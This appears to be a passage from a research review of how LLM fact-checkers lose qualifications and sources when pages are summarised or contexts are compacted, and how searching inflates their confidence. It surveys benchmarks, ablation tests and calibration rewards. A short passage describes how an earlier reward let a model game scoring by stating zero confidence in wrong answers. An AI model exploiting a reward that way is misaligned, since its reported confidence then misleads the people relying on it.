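A model may summarise each page as soon as the system opens it. In *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for long searches that involve images, the summariser receives only the first 30,000 characters of a page and writes at most five sentences.

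A model may also merge the results of one round of searching, as SAGE does with its three snippets. Finally, when the record of queries, pages and notes grows long, a model may replace most of it with a single summary and continue from there, which developers call compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now do this routinely, well before they reach the input limit, because models use very long inputs less reliably.

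A page can go through all three. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the system writes a summary before it is clear what later steps will need, and that each new compression starts from the output of the last, so it can only discard more information.

### A true summary that reverses the verdict

Suppose the question is when Aldmere Bridge opened to road traffic, and the candidate answer is 1968. The bridge and the following passage are invented:

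> Aldmere Bridge was due to open in June 1968, the date on its plaque. Cracks in the deck delayed the work. Pedestrians may have used the bridge from 1969, but the county engineer's report states that road traffic first crossed in April 1970.

A model shortens this to:

> The plaque on Aldmere Bridge dates its opening to June 1968. Cracks in the deck delayed the work.

Both sentences are faithful to the page. But a checker that reads the passage should reject 1968, while one that reads the summary will probably accept it. The summary has dropped a qualification, which is one of five common errors:

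| Error | On the page or in the log | In the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualification | The bridge was due to open in June 1968 | The plaque gives June 1968 |
| Added certainty | Pedestrians may have used it from 1969 | Pedestrians used it from 1969 |
| Inference recorded as fact | No statement that the plaque is right | The plaque confirms the answer |
| Lost source | The county engineer's report gives April 1970 | Traffic began in April 1970 |
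| Lost failed search | A search of the county archive returned an error | Nothing |

A missing fact is easier to notice when the summary drops it completely. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model's summary of 2,000 facts about drugs was about 37 times shorter than the original. When asked about 20 of the facts, the model recalled 8, reported the other 12 as missing, and gave no wrong answers. If a summary keeps a claim but drops its qualification, a checker sees no sign that anything is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a model can't detect errors from the summary alone.

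### How often summaries change decisions

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often a summary leads to a different decision from the full text. The study used 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts from large US companies. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then read either the document or the summary and estimated whether it pointed to a fall, a rise or little change in the company's share return over the next quarter.

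Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Lee and colleagues also had them reread the original documents. The table shows how often the decision changed.

| What the deciding model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A summary written with a simple prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
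| A summary written with a prompt that asks for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Chance variation between readings therefore explains only a small part of the 31.5%. Summaries from each of the four models tested with the simple prompt changed decisions more than twice as often as rereading did. Allowing summaries of up to 40 bullet points didn't eliminate the difference.

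Lee and colleagues sorted the facts in each document into headline results, context and boilerplate to find out what the summaries had left out. Context, which included caveats, comparisons and offsetting evidence, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision, 37% of the decisions on filings changed back. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts reversed only 16% to 19%. Lost context clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the changed decisions stayed changed after it was added back.

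The audit works as follows:

1. Two models each summarise the document with the prompt that asks for context.
2. A third model call compares the summaries and looks for claims or omissions on which they differ.
3. It searches the original for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them, making at least four such checks.
4. It selects the summary that overstates the source less. If they are about equal, it selects the one that covers more of the passages it checked.

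In one earnings call, managers at the arms company Lockheed Martin described a missile-defence programme as an opportunity they could not yet quantify, and warned that older programmes might bring further charges. One summary presented the missile programme as a main source of growth and left out the warning, while the other kept both the uncertainty and the warning. The audit chose the second summary. Gemini's decision was neutral when it was given either the full transcript or the second summary, but positive when it was given the first.

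The auditing model may only choose between summaries, because letting it edit them tended to make the decisions less faithful to the source. Its choices were modestly better than random ones. With Gemini as the deciding model, the summaries it chose changed 20.3% of decisions on filings and 18.5% on earnings calls, compared with 22.3% and 22.2% when the choice between the same two summaries was random. Only the difference on earnings calls was statistically significant.

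Most of the improvement on filings came from the better prompt. Unlike the simple prompt, it also stated what decision the reader would have to make, so some of the gain may come from that information. A checker can do something similar by giving the summariser the question. Including the candidate answer as well is riskier, because the summary may then favour passages that mention that answer.

These figures include every change from the model's decision on the full document, even when that decision was wrong, so some changes may be improvements. Investment judgements also depend on weighing many facts. Summarising should change the answer to a question about a single date less often, provided the summary keeps the sentence needed to answer it.

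### Added certainty

Rewriting can change how certain a text sounds even when it keeps everything else. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature in an X-ray, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

The level of certainty changed in 30% of GPT-5.4-nano's outputs and 49% of Llama 3.3 70B's, with the other three models in between. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Repeated rewriting made raised certainty more common in medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20% of the medical examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first rewrite. Telling the models to preserve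 certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

GPT-5.4-mini judged which version sounded more certain. Human raters agreed with one another only weakly on that question, so the exact rates are uncertain. The tendency for certainty to rise is still a concern for a checker that summarises the same evidence several times.

### Inferences recorded as facts

A summary of a long task usually includes plans and conclusions as well as results. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 29 sets of compaction instructions from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. Once the summary replaces the history, the agent can't tell which entries came from a tool and which the summariser inferred.

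Min and Chen studied GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated applications such as messaging and notes. They checked 26,881 summary entries against the tool outputs and the previous summary. The share of entries that lacked support was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 21.0% for decisions and 67.7% for open tasks. These shares are upper limits, because the model that judged the entries tended to miss support that was there.

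They then traced each of 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action was based on a specific entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, 3 contradicted an output, and 4 were supported.

The figure of 29 out of 35 is better evidence of how failures happen than of what caused them. An agent that works from a summary will follow the summary's entries in successful runs too, and the study doesn't report how often successful runs followed unsupported entries. The failures also came from only ten task scenarios. When Min and Chen counted each failure pattern once per scenario, 15 of 19 followed an entry.

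Their remedy, source-judged compaction, adds a filter after the summariser:

1. The summariser writes its usual summary as a list of short entries.
2. The system finds passages in the tool outputs that are relevant to the entries.
3. A judge model estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those passages or from the previous summary.
4. The system deletes entries that score below 50% and leaves the rest word for word.

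The system repeats this at every compression because the summariser keeps writing new unsupported entries. In one task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log but added that they had not meditated today. The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no", and failed in two of three runs. The judge scored the corresponding entry 0.15, and without it the agent succeeded in every run.

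The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts. OfficeBench consists of office work with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Ordinary summary | Summary with unsupported entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
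| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The choice of judge matters. When the summarising model judged its own entries, the results were worse than with no filter in three of the four settings.

In a checking loop, the filter would remove an entry such as "the plaque confirms the answer" if no page states it. It would not remove a false statement copied from a page, such as the directly stated wrong answer in *DRNoise*, because the statement has a source. Min and Chen found that supported and unsupported entries were correct about equally often, at 92.2% and 90.6%. If the filter misses an unsupported entry, that entry becomes part of the previous summary, so the next check will treat it as supported.

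### Losing track of recent steps

A summary can also change what an agent does next even when it keeps the facts. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this on AppWorld, where agents can look up most lost information again. They took decision points from recorded runs and gave MiniMax-M3 the full history and three versions that treated the recent steps differently. They sampled 24 next actions for each version and measured how far their distribution differed from that with the full history, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

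| History given to the agent | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Earlier summary, then the recent steps in full | 0.149 |
| Updated summary that covers the recent steps | 0.233 |
| Earlier summary alone, recent steps left out | 0.289 |

Keeping the recent steps in full reduced the difference by 0.140 compared with leaving them out. Summarising them reduced it by only 0.056, losing about 60% of the benefit.

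Min and colleagues also let the agents continue from 590 points where compression had taken place. On their first step, agents given the new summary made about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 than agents given the uncompressed recent steps. They also repeated more of their earlier actions. At points where a recorded run had ended, agents under the tightest limit stopped in 44.6% of samples with the summary and 66.6% with the full history. A checker with the same problem would repeat old searches or keep looking after it had settled the question.

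The study could not fully separate three possible causes. The summary may leave information out, describe progress wrongly, or contain the right information in a form the agent doesn't use. A longer summary might fix the first problem without fixing the third.

### Choosing what to keep

*ACON* (2025) improves the instructions given to the summariser. It takes tasks that succeeded with the full history but failed with a compressed one, compares the two runs, and has a model revise the instructions accordingly. It cut the largest input by 26% to 54% and performed slightly worse than with the full history.

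A run may contain several compressions, however, and its final result doesn't identify the harmful one. PAIR, which Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, introduced, tests each compression separately. It restores the situation at that point, continues several times from the full context and several times from the summary, and allows no further compression. The harm is then:

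harm = success rate from the full context − success rate from the summary

If 8 of 9 continuations succeed with the full context and 5 of 9 succeed with the summary, the harm is 0.33. Min and colleagues prove that the drop in success rate caused by compression equals the expected sum of these harms over a run.

They measured 197 compressions, with nine continuations of each kind. Of these compressions, 151 made the remaining task longer, usually by a few steps, but only 11 lowered the success rate by more than half. Of the 67 compressions in failed runs, 43 made no difference to the chance of success, and 27 of the 130 in successful runs lowered it. With nine continuations, some of the smaller differences must be due to chance, but a run's final result is still a poor guide to whether a particular summary was good.

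PAIR gives the harmful cases to a model, which works out what each summary lost and revises the relevant part of the instructions. The system then tries five revised versions on complete tasks and keeps the best. A developer could test a checker the same way, by running it repeatedly on the saved pages and on the notes and comparing the verdicts.

FOCUS makes its choice during the task instead. Dixit, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, divide the history into steps, each with the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. When the history gets too long:

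1. A model, which can be smaller than the agent, drafts several plans for the rest of the task and cites the past steps that each part of a plan needs.
2. Each past step gets a score equal to the share of plans that cite it.
3. The system keeps the steps that score above a threshold.
4. A second pass looks through the others for failed attempts and similar steps whose loss could lead the agent to repeat a mistake.
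5. The system keeps the selected steps word for word and deletes the rest.

With GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, the second pass raised accuracy from 56.5% to 64.9%. It made results slightly worse on OfficeBench and on a set of combined factual questions, so it seems to help most where failed actions have serious consequences.

FOCUS doesn't rewrite anything, so it avoids the errors that rewriting can introduce. But if a checker's plans are all designed to confirm 1968, they may never cite the report that gives 1970, so the second pass should also recover any passage that contradicts the candidate answer.

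### When compression matches or beats the full history

Compression doesn't always reduce accuracy. TRACE, a method from the study of execution instability, improves the summariser's instructions by testing individual compressions. The table compares it with PAIR and with FOCUS, including its second pass.

| Method and model | Benchmark | Full history | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld | 84.1% | 84.7% |
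| PAIR, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| PAIR, GPT-5.6 Luna | Simulated retail service | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| TRACE, Kimi-K2.7-Code | AppWorld | 82.7% | 84.5% |
| TRACE, MiniMax-M3 | AppWorld | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| FOCUS, GPT-4.1 | AppWorld | 56.0% | 64.9% |
| FOCUS, GPT-4.1 | OfficeBench | 76.8% | 77.9% |

Most of the gains are too small to mean much, and the gain on OfficeBench is a single task out of 95. The exception is FOCUS on AppWorld, where GPT-4.1 solved about 15 more of the 168 tasks. When given the full history, GPT-4.1 was the weakest of these agents, and it may have had the most to gain from a shorter one.

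Search agents can be more accurate when they delete their entire history. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 47.0% to 57.6% when the agent deleted all earlier tool results once the context passed a set length and restarted from the question. On 200 BrowseComp questions, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reached 57.0% with summaries and 66.0% when it discarded everything. A long record of failed searches can evidently make an agent less accurate. These results don't show that summaries preserve evidence, and a checker that deletes the pages it retrieved can no longer cite them.

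The agent in *Traverse* (2026) records the evidence and its failed hypotheses before it clears its context and starts again. In one search for a baseball player, it noted that its assumption about the current roster had been wrong, then extended the search to former players.

Lee and colleagues report that a commercial system's forecasts of share returns correlated 8.3% more strongly with actual returns when it used audited summaries than when it used the original documents. But the production version goes back to the original document when a summary changes the decision and the audit can't resolve the difference.

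### Full pages compared with summaries

Most of this evidence concerns financial decisions or agents at work, and it may not carry over to checking answers. A direct test would give the same model full pages and then summaries of them, and compare its verdicts. No one seems to have published such a test for language-model checkers, and SAGE tested its summary only together with reflection.

*Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest test, which used people rather than language models as judges. The researchers asked 200 online workers to rate political statements on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Half could open full web pages, and the other half could open summaries by Llama 3 8B. Both groups matched the experts' exact rating 31% of the time. When the researchers took the most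 common rating for each statement, the match rate was 42% with pages and 38% with summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers with summaries completed more ratings. But accuracy was so low in both groups that harm from the summaries would be hard to see, and workers could rate a statement from the titles and snippets without opening anything.

In *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested summaries in an automatic fact-checking system, using Qwen3-8B to reduce each page to one paragraph. They measured how much of the gold evidence the system's evidence covered. Summarising raised this score from 0.370 to 0.483 with three documents and from 0.487 to 0.510 with five, but lowered it from 0.522 to 0.487 with ten. They didn't compare verdicts with and without the summaries.

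The effect of summarising a page in a question-answering system depends on what the summary has to preserve. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant, removed its summarising step because the step was deleting the numbers needed to answer questions.

Comparing verdicts alone could also hide the damage done by summarising. Fact-checking models often keep their verdict after researchers remove the evidence for it, according to *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026). A checker that remembers when London Bridge opened may give the right verdict even if the summary is useless. A fair test would need answers that the model can't judge from memory.

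### Notes that can survive compression

The safest approach is to store the evidence outside the model's context and use notes as a guide to it. Before summarising a page, the system should save its text, address and date. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a similar method called folding, in which the agent sees a short digest of each earlier attempt and, unlike with a running summary, can reopen any attempt in full.

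The checker should then copy the sentences that bear on the answer, including any that contradict it, before it writes a summary. The page-reading prompt in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) does this by requesting excerpts and a summary in separate fields. For Aldmere Bridge, the note could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bridge opened to road traffic in April 1970 |
| Quotation | "road traffic first crossed in April 1970" |
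| Source | County engineer's report, as cited on the page, with the page's address |
| Certainty | Stated without qualification |
| Conflict | The plaque gives June 1968, which was the planned date |
| Inference by the checker | The candidate answer is probably the planned date |
| Failed searches | County archive, returned an error |

Separate fields also help qualifications survive later compression. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and level of certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. After severe compression by Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Lengthening the bracketed text didn't help.

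Many qualifications disappeared even with labels, although the word limits were extreme (12 or 25 words for eight notes). The advantage of labels was smallest for claims on which sources disagreed, and close to zero with Sonnet. Each source should therefore have its own note, so that the plaque and the engineer's report aren't combined in one sentence.

Before giving a verdict, the checker should reopen the saved pages the decision depends on and read the quotations in context. For a simple factual answer, this usually means one or two pages. If a page and its note disagree, the checker should judge from the page and reread the other pages that the same model summarised in that round.

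## Reaching a verdict and a level of confidence

By this point the checker has reopened its saved pages and found the passage that decides the question. It can still misread the passage, rely on memory instead, or become more confident than the passage justifies just because it has searched.

### Wrong verdicts from the right evidence

About a third of SAGE's disagreements with human raters came from faulty reasoning about accurate evidence. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, measured how often this happens when a model is given only the gold evidence. Five open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, judged whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim and were right 61% to 85% of the time. On HOVER, a set of claims that combine several facts, the gold evidence raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy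 only from 64% to 65%.

Bernardelle and colleagues then placed the same evidence within filler text from Wikipedia's article on the llama. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested the evidence at 11 positions. The table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles. Each range runs from the accuracy at the worst length to the accuracy at the best.

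| Model | Claim alone | Gold evidence alone | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |

Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the evidence in the middle of the longest text than with no evidence. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew, but both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, so the results don't establish a safe length.

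Real search results may distract a model more than text about llamas does, because they discuss the same subject as the claim. But Qwen3-32B was steadier than the older models, and the best models of late 2026 may be steadier still. A simple precaution is to include only the question, the candidate answer and the relevant quotations in context in the final call, instead of the whole search log. If the text has to be long, the deciding passage should go at the start or the end.

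### Verdicts that survive without their evidence

A checker can also reach the right verdict without using the evidence it cites. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* tests for this as follows:

1. The model reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and cites the sentences it relied on.
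2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this for four rounds, each time deleting whatever the model has just cited.

Every claim in the test had evidence for or against it. A model that relies on that evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is removed. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept on FEVER. The last two rows show Llama 3.1 8B after two kinds of extra training.

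| Model | Accuracy before deletion | Share kept after one round | Share kept after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama, REAL training | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Keeping a verdict after one round isn't always a fault, because the list may contain a second sentence that supports it, but that explanation is less convincing after four rounds. In one example, Llama accepted that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the researchers deleted the sentence that showed this, the model kept its verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence instead.

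Llama's answer about Queen is correct, so the false citation does no harm there. In a self-check, though, a model that has memorized the wrong date, 1894, may accept that date and cite a source that doesn't support it.

The researchers' remedy, REAL, trains a model on two versions of each claim. The first includes all the sentences, and its target is the correct verdict with citations. The second leaves out the gold evidence, and its target is "not enough information". That target would be wrong if the remaining sentences still settled the claim, and the original labels often miss such sentences. Three other models therefore look for them first, and the researchers add any that at least two models identify to the gold evidence.

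Some of the contrast with ordinary training comes from the study's design, which left out claims originally labelled "not enough information", so ordinary training gave the model no examples of when to abstain. Adding some might have achieved part of what REAL did. REAL also did worse on ClimateFEVER before any deletion, scoring 74.9% compared with 84.5% for ordinary training. The grading counted every abstention as an error, so part of that gap may come from REAL abstaining on claims that the other model had judged from memory.

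### Treating a search as proof

Searching can also make a model more confident in wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-3B. The model answered questions rather than checking existing answers, first from memory, then with a tool and instructions for using it, and finally after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for mathematics.

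Xuan and colleagues averaged the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers. They included only questions it got wrong in all three settings, so the averages cover the same questions.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: memory → prompted → trained | Confidence when wrong: memory → prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
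| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

Training the model to use search made it more accurate than when it answered from memory, but also more confident in the answers it still got wrong. Training it to use code also improved accuracy, but lowered its confidence in wrong answers. Both changes in confidence were statistically significant.

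Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, so the model can tell that something is wrong. But a search engine returns results whether or not they answer the question. The model may then mistake having results for having a correct answer, especially if the pages share words with the question. It may also treat the search itself as "due diligence".

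This explanation is plausible, but the pilot doesn't test it. A test could compare whether confidence rises as much after irrelevant results as after useful ones. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* recognised nearly all useless results when asked about them, so if Xuan and colleagues are right, the problem may be that models state their confidence without first checking whether the results are useful.

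The tool also differed by subject, with search used for facts and code for mathematics. When Qwen had only instructions for using code, its accuracy and confidence both fell. Its confidence may have fallen simply because its programs were failing.

The measure also leaves out right answers, which matter for calibration as a whole. On Natural Questions, the trained search agent's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.528. It was right 43% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 96%. The pilot has no such figure for answers from memory, but if the model's overall confidence was close to the 88% it stated on wrong answers, the gap was about 72 points. Search therefore probably narrowed the overall gap, because accuracy rose more than confidence did, though the model stated its remaining wrong answers with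 more confidence.

Nor did code make confidence trustworthy. On AIME 2024, the trained agent's calibration error was 0.692, larger than the search agent's on Natural Questions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for search rewards right answers and ignores stated confidence. Xuan and colleagues changed the reward to include the confidence *q*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

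reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂ × q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence counts. The table applies the formula to two answers about London Bridge, with both weights set to 1. It also shows an earlier reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and correctness.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Earlier reward | Margin-separated reward |
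|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 (right) | 90% | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 1973 (right) | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1894 (wrong) | 90% | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 1894 (wrong) | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When a model reports no confidence, the earlier reward gives a right answer no more than a wrong one. The model can therefore avoid losing points by giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them. The new formula gives right answers at least 1 point more than wrong ones at any level of confidence.

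With equal weights, the average score is also highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.96 points on average, while stating 95% earns 0.84. With unequal weights, the best confidence to state would differ from the true chance. If β₁ were twice as large as β₂, it would be 75% for the same answer.

After training with the earlier reward, Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. With the margin-separated reward, the error fell to 0.303 and accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%. The next table shows results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions that the researchers did not use in training.

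| Model | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, new reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 36.6% | 0.610 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 40.9% | 0.441 | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 41.8% | 0.287 | 0.106 |

On all three models and all three sets of factual questions, the training made confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, rather than just lowering them all.

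Better search results can also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. When Xuan and colleagues replaced the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in these tests with live web search, the ordinary 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 34.8% to 76.2%. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the agent's average confidence could then be at most 24 points too high. That is a large improvement without any calibration training, although it would disappear on questions where the web search fails.

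### Confidence in larger models

The pilot used a single model with 3 billion parameters, and no published test seems to have repeated its comparison on a leading model of 2026. Larger models are often overconfident when they search, but this varies a great deal between models.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six leading models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The models searched a folder that contained either only the relevant documents or many others as well. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

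| Model | Folder | Answers at 90% or more | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All documents | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | All documents | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was about as overconfident with only the relevant documents as with the full folder, so irrelevant material can't be the main cause of its overconfidence. Fable 5 was well calibrated with only the relevant documents but somewhat overconfident with the full folder.

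Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full folder had a confidence of at least 80%. But the grading software had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and provisional regrading lowered the figure to about 50%. The same fault probably makes GPT-5.6 Sol look more overconfident than it was.

The gaps between confidence and accuracy are larger on harder questions. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with live web search on 544 questions designed to require long searches. GPT-5.5 was right 34.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 48%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15.6% with an error of 31%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.3% with an error of 72%. A model that reported its uncertainty accurately would have a small calibration error, although Zhao and colleagues interpret these errors as a sign of uncertainty. Some models left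 out their confidence, which makes the calibration figures less reliable.

Neither study compared search with memory, so they don't show whether search caused the overconfidence. Both also tested answering questions rather than checking existing answers. Two other studies tested tasks closer to checking, and their results are more encouraging.

In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge 3,996 possible answers to medical questions one at a time. It was right 88.9% of the time from memory and 95.6% when given a written chain of medical reasoning. Its confidence also separated right verdicts from wrong ones more clearly with the reasoning. This suggests that good evidence can make confidence more informative. However, the reasoning chains came with the question set and drew on expert explanations and a validated medical database, so they resemble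 gold evidence more than search results.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reduced the calibration error of Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence on scientific claims from 23.5% to 12.9%. It replaced the model's stated confidence with a score that combined the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning.

Confidence scores can help decide which verdicts to examine first, even when they are poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches this conclusion for agents doing tasks other than checking answers, whose scores were useful for ranking but too high to read as probabilities. A checker's reported confidence of 95% is therefore not enough to pass an answer unless measured error rates support that threshold.

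### Testing a single verdict

When a verdict matters, three tests can show what it rests on.

The checker should first quote the passage that decides the verdict. Software can confirm that the quotation appears word for word on the saved page. A fresh model call then receives only the question, the candidate answer and the quotation with its surrounding text, and gives its own verdict. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which a model merely asserts, from a "receipt", which another person can trace to a saved file and verify.

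Next, remove the passage, along with any copies and any notes based on it, and ask again in a new conversation. The result needs some interpretation:

| Verdict after removal | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | The verdict depended on the passage | Check that the passage is reliable |
| Unchanged, with a new citation | There is more evidence, or the new citation is irrelevant | Read the new passage |
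| Unchanged, with no citation | The checker is relying on memory | Label the verdict as coming from memory |
| Reversed | The remaining pages conflict with the passage, or the checker is guessing | Compare the pages and repeat the test |

In the evidence-deletion study, at most 3% of verdicts on any claim set switched directly between "support" and "refute", so such a reversal is worth investigating.

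A change in stated confidence is a weaker signal than a change of verdict. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models the same three-step question with different amounts of the supporting evidence. For each version, they compared the model's confidence before answering with how often it then answered correctly. As the evidence changed, the correlation between confidence and success rate was only 0.43 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.27 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on these varied sets of evidence raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.72. Without such training, a model's confidence may barely change when the passage it needed is removed.

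The final step is to ask the checker what evidence would reverse its verdict. If it has rejected 1894 as the date of the present London Bridge, it might name an official record that gives that year. It should then look for that evidence in the saved pages, and run one more search if it hasn't already looked elsewhere. If the checker can't name any such evidence, its verdict probably isn't based on the evidence it has.

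Asking a model to look for faults may also produce a better-calibrated confidence estimate than asking it to confirm an answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Of the methods tested, telling the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. The agents were doing other kinds of work, so the instruction still needs to be tested on verdicts about answers.

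When the checker has probably memorized a fact, one can change the passage instead of removing it. If a copy of the bridge's history is edited to give 1975 instead of the correct year, 1973, a checker instructed to judge only from that page should accept 1975 as the answer. If it rejects 1975 in favor of 1973, it is judging from memory.

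## Choosing among answers and revising them

After the checker rejects 1894, the system still needs an answer to show. It can collect several candidate answers and choose the one that does best when checked, or it can revise the rejected answer. Both approaches rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it.

### Is checking easier than finding?

Checking a Sudoku solution is clearly easier than finding it, since a finished grid only has to be tested against the rules. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, argue that many hard search questions work the same way. In one of their examples, the task is to identify a 1992 video game whose series meets several other conditions, such as the fifth game being the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could mean looking through dozens of series, but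 checking a proposed game takes only a few searches for each condition.

Researchers counted how many tool calls three open-weight models made on average to find an answer, and how many to check one. GAIA is a set of realistic assistant tasks, and most of its questions need less searching than BrowseComp's.

| Model | BrowseComp, finding | BrowseComp, checking | GAIA, finding | GAIA, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
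| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
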